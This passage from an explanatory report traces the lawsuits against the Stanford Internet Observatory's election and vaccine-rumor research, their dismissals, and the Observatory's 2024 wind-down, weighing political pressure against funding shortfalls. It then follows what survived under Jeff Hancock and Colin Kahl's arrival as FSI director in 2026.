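Hines ran the group Health Freedom Louisiana, and Hoft founded The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing website. America First Legal, a conservative legal group founded by Stephen Miller, filed their class action on May 2, 2023. The defendants also included Kate Starbird of the University of Washington, Graphika, the Atlantic Council's research lab and the Aspen Institute. In the complaint, the lawyers called the research "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history".

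A Fifth Circuit panel heard arguments in the case in July 2024 and asked the lawyers how *Murthy* affected it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Censorship Case Faces 5th Circuit Standing Queries* (2024). That December, Doughty, who also presided over this case, refused to dismiss it and let the plaintiffs collect evidence about the defendants' connections with Louisiana. The plaintiffs alleged that the researchers had coordinated with state officials, assigned analysts to follow rumors from Louisiana and got Louisianans censored. America First Legal announced the ruling under the word "VICTORY", and one of its lawyers predicted that the documents would prove "active steps to censor citizens".

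Doughty dismissed the whole case on July 1, 2026, ruling that the plaintiffs lacked standing and that the court lacked jurisdiction over the defendants. By then the two plaintiffs' claims looked quite different.

Hines had almost no evidence. Her content appeared in only one ticket, because the Democratic National Committee had sent the partnership more than 200 web addresses on September 8, 2020, and one led to her post. In that post she urged people to lobby for an end to the public health emergency. An analyst marked it as out of scope, and Facebook never took it down. The next day, Facebook removed a different post of hers, which linked to an article called "Masks Don't Work", and limited the reach of her page. She argued that the timing was suspicious.

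Hoft had more evidence. Nineteen tickets involved The Gateway Pundit's articles or social media posts, and in some of them the researchers had recommended that a platform remove a post. According to the passages from Doughty's opinion in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), the platforms sometimes replied that they were reviewing a post or that it broke no rule. Other tickets recorded that a platform had acted or had already added a label. DiResta (2026) noted in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that Facebook had labeled one post hours before the researchers reported it. The tickets didn't show what the platforms had done because of the reports.

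Hoft also could not connect the tickets to government coercion. Doughty agreed with the defendants that there was no factual basis for concluding that either project had coerced a platform into censoring the plaintiffs. Twitter suspended Hoft's account in February 2021, and the partnership's files contained no communication with Twitter about him in the period before the suspension. The finding does not rule out that the researchers got posts removed, and the defendants themselves accepted that platforms "sometimes took action" after hearing from the partnership.

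Doughty first dismissed the case with prejudice, which would have prevented the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again. He soon issued a second order that made the dismissal without prejudice, and he gave no explanation. The change was probably a correction. A court that finds it has no jurisdiction normally dismisses without prejudice, since it has no power to decide who is right. Techdirt, which strongly supports the researchers, published concerns that the plaintiffs might sue again.

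Hoft did not appeal, according to *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026). Hines appealed, and three Fifth Circuit judges ruled against her on November 24, 2026. They considered only her claims against Stanford and Stamos, so no appeals court has examined the nineteen Gateway Pundit tickets.

Reason's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Over Facebook Removal* (2026) quotes the judges as calling traceability "the whole ball game". Facebook had labeled about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content in April 2020 alone, three months before the partnership existed, and Hines had been deliberately working around its moderation. She didn't dispute that Facebook's action against her fit its policies. Her lawyers suggested that unseen Slack or Zoom messages might show contact between the researchers and Facebook, but they had never asked the lower court to order Stanford to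 produce more. The judges held that timing alone was too weak a link. Because the dismissal remains without prejudice, Hines could in theory sue again.

### The Texas case

*Dressen v. Flaherty* relates more closely to the Virality Project's work. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2023), a legal group that opposes what it sees as overreach by federal agencies, filed the suit on May 22, 2023. Its clients belonged to online support groups for people who believed that vaccines had injured them. They alleged that the White House, several agencies and the Virality Project had worked with platforms to monitor and censor those groups.

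In December 2025, a magistrate judge held that the Texas court had no jurisdiction over the individual officials. He thought some of the plaintiffs' claims against them were plausible, including the claim that Surgeon General Vivek Murthy had pressed Facebook to keep changing its misinformation rules. The claims against Stanford failed earlier, on traceability, because he found no real allegation that Stanford had caused a platform to censor anything "in a manner inconsistent with the platform's misinformation policies" (quoted in Goldman, *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)*). Under this demanding test, someone would apparently have no case against Stanford even if the Virality Project reported their post and a platform removed it under an existing rule.

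The district court dismissed the suit, and the plaintiffs have asked the Fifth Circuit to revive it, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to Fifth Circuit*. The alliance complains that the court ended the case before its clients could collect any evidence. The ruling is therefore less informative than the one in *Hines*, because it addresses what the plaintiffs failed to allege, not what the project's files would show.

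### Who answered, and in whose name

The Observatory answered first, in an unsigned fact sheet in March 2023. It responded to the claim that the partnership had been a substitute for the Disinformation Governance Board, a short-lived body at the Department of Homeland Security, by saying that the partnership started in 2020 and the board became public in April 2022. On federal funding, it said its National Science Foundation grant, awarded in 2021, was worth $748,437 over five years.

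Other replies have held up less well. The Stanford Internet Observatory wrote that the partnership "did not make recommendations to the platforms about what actions they should take". The Fifth Circuit judges found that its participants sometimes made such recommendations, and Doughty found that some of the Gateway Pundit tickets contained recommendations to remove posts. In the fact sheet, the Observatory also described the list in the Virality Project's email to Twitter as "categories of allegations" about vaccines, but did not mention that one category was true content.

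Stanford itself said much less in public. In March 2023, ProPublica asked the university whether it stood by the research. Stanford did not answer or make Stamos or DiResta available, and referred the reporters to the fact sheet. The University of Washington had received a similar letter from Jordan, and its spokesman said the university "stands behind this important research". Neither university had yet been sued in *Hines* or *Dressen*, so those cases can't explain why their responses differed.

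Bellinger's firm, Arnold & Porter, represented Stanford in the *Hines* appeal as well as before the committee. The defense in court was more careful than the fact sheet. The defendants admitted sending some of the Gateway Pundit tickets to platforms, but argued that the companies had judged the posts independently under their existing policies.

DiResta has been the most outspoken of the researchers, although she held back during the case. She says that Doughty's *Murthy* opinion quoted her four times as saying something she never said, and that she couldn't respond as she wanted because he was also the judge in *Hines*. After the dismissal, she called the censorship theory "a hoax". She was grateful for Stanford's legal defense but complained that the university "did not want to fight in the court of public opinion". She lost her job at the Observatory, so she is hardly a neutral witness,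 but Stanford's reply to ProPublica fits her description.

We found no public statement by McFaul about the subpoena, the committee's report or the lawsuits, though he writes and broadcasts a great deal and may well have commented in passing. The fact sheet appeared on FSI's website while he was director, but it doesn't mention him, and the Observatory wrote it to defend its own work. Bellinger spoke to the committee as the university's lawyer. McFaul may have defended the researchers within Stanford or helped decide how the university responded, but neither the fact sheet nor the legal defense is evidence of what he thought.

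## Why was the Observatory wound down, and what was left of it?

Alex Stamos left as the Observatory's director in November 2023, five months after the House Judiciary Committee interviewed him, and stayed at Stanford as a lecturer. In late May 2024, the Election Integrity Partnership announced on its website that it had finished its work after the 2022 election and "will not be working on the 2024 or future elections", according to Piper (2024). Renée DiResta left in early June, when Stanford did not renew her contract.

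The technology newsletter Platformer broke the story on June 13 in *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. The team then had eight people. One more contract was expiring that month, and other staff had heard they should look for jobs elsewhere. Platformer's sources expected Jeff Hancock, the communication professor who was the Observatory's faculty sponsor, to take over what remained. Later in June, National Review's *House Republicans Aren't Done Investigating Defunct Stanford 'Misinformation' Research Center* reported that the Observatory had three employees.

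Stanford disputed this almost immediately, first in an email to Platformer and then in a statement on the Observatory's website. The Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO) wrote that the university "has not shut down or dismantled SIO as a result of outside pressure". It added that its founding grants would soon run out and that it was looking for new funding. The denial could mean either that the Observatory was not being dismantled or that it was shrinking for some reason other than outside pressure.

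### Political pressure or a shortage of money?

Platformer's reporters inferred that Stanford had concluded the Observatory was more trouble than it was worth. *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) quotes a Washington Post passage in which a source said that two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries had cost the university millions of dollars in legal fees. Platformer counted three lawsuits. Nobody has published the exact amount of the fees. DiResta wrote in a New York Times essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *I study disinformation. This election will be grim* (2024), that the committee also asked students who had worked on the election project for recorded testimony.

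But shrinking the Observatory couldn't recover those costs or end the cases. The plaintiffs were suing over work from 2020 and 2021, and *Hines v. Stamos* went on for two more years before a judge dismissed it in July 2026. The cuts didn't satisfy Jim Jordan either. He celebrated the news with "Free speech wins again!" and then wrote to Stanford's lawyer that the 2023 subpoena also covered any successor to the Observatory. He wanted to know by July 1 whether anyone at Stanford would support "monitoring, analysis, or research of Americans' election-related speech" before the 2024 vote. He was asking about research itself, as well as contacts with officials and platforms. Leaving election monitoring could still protect Stanford from new claims, which may have mattered a good deal with a presidential election five months away.

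The timing of the grants supports Stanford's explanation. Craig Newmark's foundation had given its $5 million in July 2019, almost exactly five years earlier. Spread evenly, that $1 million a year probably wouldn't have covered a staff of eight. But Stanford didn't say which grants were ending, when, or how much was left. Some money had longer to run, but it wouldn't necessarily have been available for salaries on other projects. The National Science Foundation's five-year grant dated from 2021, and the Omidyar Network paid for the Observatory's journal separately.

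DiResta gave a mixed explanation a few months later. She told Chopra and Pigman (2024), in *US disinformation researcher laments 'incredible witch hunt'*, that Stanford had decided not to continue rapid-response election research, and she explained the lost jobs by saying that "many of our contracts weren't renewed for funding reasons". Her account is useful evidence because she had every reason to blame the politicians, and did blame them for much else.

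The harder question is why the Observatory couldn't replace the money. The Washington Post reported that it had struggled to raise funds in an increasingly hostile climate, according to an NPR story carried as Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks*. It had also lost Stamos, its main fundraiser. But Jackson (2024), in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, reached a different conclusion after talking to researchers and funders across the field. They told him that foundations had held up better than expected, while cautious universities were declining to raise money for such work. He put the main blame on Stanford. His interviews were about the field in general and don't show that any foundation offered to rescue the Observatory. (DiResta also sits on the board of Tech Policy Press,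 which published the article, although the editors said she had no part in it.)

### The McCourt money

The day after Platformer's report, Shellenberger, in *Victory! Stanford Shuts Down Censorship Operation*, quoted a passage from the report which said that Stanford had cut off Frank McCourt's funding to the Observatory. McCourt, a former owner of the Los Angeles Dodgers, funds Project Liberty, which promotes a redesign of the internet's infrastructure. According to the quoted passage, the Observatory had other sources of money, but some of its staff took the decision as a sign that Stanford "had soured on its commitment to their work". Piper reported the same thing. The passage is missing from a later version of Platformer's article, which includes Stanford's response, so Platformer may have withdrawn it.

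If the passage was right, it damages Stanford's account, since the university would have helped cause the shortage it cited. Shellenberger's newsletter later gave a conflicting version, in which McCourt cut the funding himself. The first version is at least possible given how the gift was structured. Stanford lists three hubs for its Project Liberty work, including the Cyber Policy Center, so people at Stanford may have had some say in how to divide the money. McCourt's institute was still supporting Stanford research in 2025, so he had not broken with the university. None of this establishes how much funding the Observatory lost or who made the decision.

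### Why Stamos left, and why Washington carried on

Stanford's statement said that Stamos had "stepped back for personal reasons". The Washington Post reportedly attributed his decision to the toll of the political pressure. The two accounts are compatible, since exhaustion after months of subpoenas and lawsuits is also a personal reason. In a joint statement in June 2024, Stamos and DiResta called the attacks politically motivated, thanked Stanford for defending their work before the Supreme Court and hoped it would support the rest of the team. They didn't explain his departure. Stamos was still interested in the subject that spring, when he interviewed Kate Starbird, who led the University of Washington's half of the election project, on a podcast.

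Starbird's group is the best available comparison. It had faced the same committee and lawsuit as the Observatory, but it continued to study election rumors in 2024, as KUOW's *UW will continue disinformation research as Stanford program falters* reported. A spokeswoman for her university told Piper that its support for the group was "unwavering." So a university could continue this kind of research despite political attacks.

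The comparison has limits because Starbird was a professor, while Stamos was a lecturer by the time of the cuts and DiResta worked on a contract that Stanford could let expire. Both groups had also lost much of their access to social media data, according to InvestigateWest's *The University of Washington is trying to weather a storm of setbacks*. Neither Stanford nor its critics emphasized this problem. On the podcast, Stamos asked Starbird whether "the golden age of quantitative social science on social media" was over. The kind of live monitoring the partnership did in 2020 would have been harder in 2024 even with a full staff and no subpoenas.

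The most plausible explanation is that the Observatory really was short of money, the attacks made the shortage harder to fix, and Stanford chose not to cover it. An eight-person team was small for an institute of FSI's size, although donors often restrict how an institute can spend their gifts. The legal bills probably influenced the decision to give up election monitoring, but it is harder to say whether they also influenced the decision on contracts.

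### Who made the decisions?

No published account names the person who decided on the contracts or the budget. DiResta says "Stanford" did. Platformer refers to "the university", and Stanford's own statement is unsigned. The decision could have come from Hancock, the Cyber Policy Center's directors, FSI, the Law School or the university's central administration, or several together.

No account places McFaul in those decisions either. He directed the institute that housed the Observatory, so he may well have known about the cuts in advance or approved them, but that is a guess from his job title. His letter in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Annual Report 2024* (2024), written at the end of that year, doesn't mention the Observatory. It praises two projects at Hancock's Social Media Lab, one studying how social media affects adolescents' well-being and the other teaching people to judge whether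 online information is authentic. Letters to donors seldom dwell on cuts, so the omission is weak evidence of his views. The letter does show that FSI was still promoting work on misinformation six months after the Observatory's election team broke up, with the emphasis now on helping readers.

### What continued under Hancock

Platformer and Stanford agreed about most of what would survive but appeared to contradict each other on elections. Platformer reported that the Observatory would do no research on the 2024 election or later ones, while Stanford said in a statement that its staff would study "psychological and media research questions" about misinformation around the 2024 vote. Those questions are close to Hancock's own field, and studying them does not require sending posts to platforms. The College Fix's *Stanford insists Internet Observatory, which engaged in election-time censorship,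 will stay open* reports that a spokeswoman, when asked for details of the election research, pointed to the statement and did not answer a follow-up email.

| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Live monitoring of election rumors | Stanford ended it |
| Research on the psychology of election misinformation | Stanford said it would continue in 2024 |
| Child safety | Stanford said it would continue under Hancock |
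| *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* | Stanford said it would continue, and it had its own grant |
| Trust and Safety Research Conference | The Cyber Policy Center held it in September 2025 |
| Trust and Safety Teaching Consortium | Stanford said it would continue |

Of the parts of the Observatory that survived, the conference has the clearest later record. Its 2025 program included cybercrime, fraud, content moderation and AI alignment, according to The Stanford Review's *Stanford's Cyber Policy Center Coordinates International Internet Censorship*. The Review, a conservative student paper, says the Cyber Policy Center hosted the conference and describes the Observatory as "now-shuttered".

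The paper is not very reliable on the Observatory's history. The same article claims that platforms removed about a third of "millions" of flagged posts, when the partnership's own check found only about 630 gone. Still, it seems right that the Observatory's name had largely dropped out of use for new work by 2025. Its old web pages remain online, including the statement that it had not closed. Stanford doesn't seem to have announced a formal end to it, and it is unclear whether any active work still uses the name in 2026. DiResta is now an associate research professor at Georgetown University, according to DiResta's website.

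### The October 2025 letter

On September 24, 2025, the evening before the conference, the Cyber Policy Center and the Social Media Lab held a private dinner for 21 people, including academics and officials from Australia, Brazil, Britain and the European Union. Julie Inman Grant, who regulates online safety as Australia's eSafety commissioner, gave the keynote. McCourt's Project Liberty Institute paid for the event, according to the Review.

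Someone leaked the agenda, titled "Compliance and Enforcement in a Rapidly Evolving Landscape". The organizers wanted closer networks among regulators, academics and technology experts, and proposed working groups. They planned to give participants a private summary and publish a modified version on Stanford's website.

On October 22, Jordan wrote to Hancock demanding documents and messages about the dinner by November 5 and telling Stanford to preserve its records, according to Public's *House Judiciary Chairman Jim Jordan Demands Stanford Turn Over Documents*. He was concerned that foreign governments could affect what Americans see by making platforms remove posts worldwide, and he said that Inman Grant had defended such orders. He also noted that Hancock had been the Observatory's faculty director and accused Stanford's lawyers of misleading the committee in the earlier investigation.

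A regulator in Canberra who orders a platform to delete a post worldwide does affect American readers, and Congress has a legitimate interest in that. The evidence about Stanford's part in it is much weaker. The published quotations from the agenda concern cooperation on enforcement in general and don't mention removing any American's posts. Inman Grant's office told Shellenberger that it had no role in regulating hate speech or disinformation in the United States. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, said its own work was about protecting people in the UK. But the organizers hurt their own case by refusing to discuss the event. One of them, Sunny Liu, told the Review that participants were "unable to talk" about it and that Stanford would publish a statement.

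Neither that statement nor a reply to Jordan seems to have been published. Public raised the possibility of a subpoena, but there is no sign that the committee issued one over the dinner. Hancock may have answered privately, as Stanford did with many of the committee's earlier requests.

### Colin Kahl takes over

Colin Kahl succeeded McFaul as director of FSI on January 1, 2026. Kahl, a political scientist, was under secretary of defense for policy, the Pentagon's third-highest civilian post, from 2021 to 2023. Before becoming director, he ran FSI's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, one of the Cyber Policy Center's original four programs, which by then belonged to CISAC. The program studies cybersecurity, AI, and how the United States and its allies can stay ahead in AI. FSI quoted McFaul as saying he was "thrilled" by the choice.

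In *Beginning a New Chapter at the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies*, Kahl named AI, biotechnology, rivalry between the major powers, climate change and threats to democracy among the forces shaping the current era. He studies the geopolitical effects of new technologies, especially AI. He wanted to build "stronger bridges between technologists, entrepreneurs, and policymakers" and to connect Silicon Valley with Washington, a goal close to McFaul's for the Cyber Policy Center. He also promised to run FSI on a nonpartisan basis and offer policy advice "regardless of who is in power". He did not mention the Observatory, social media or misinformation.
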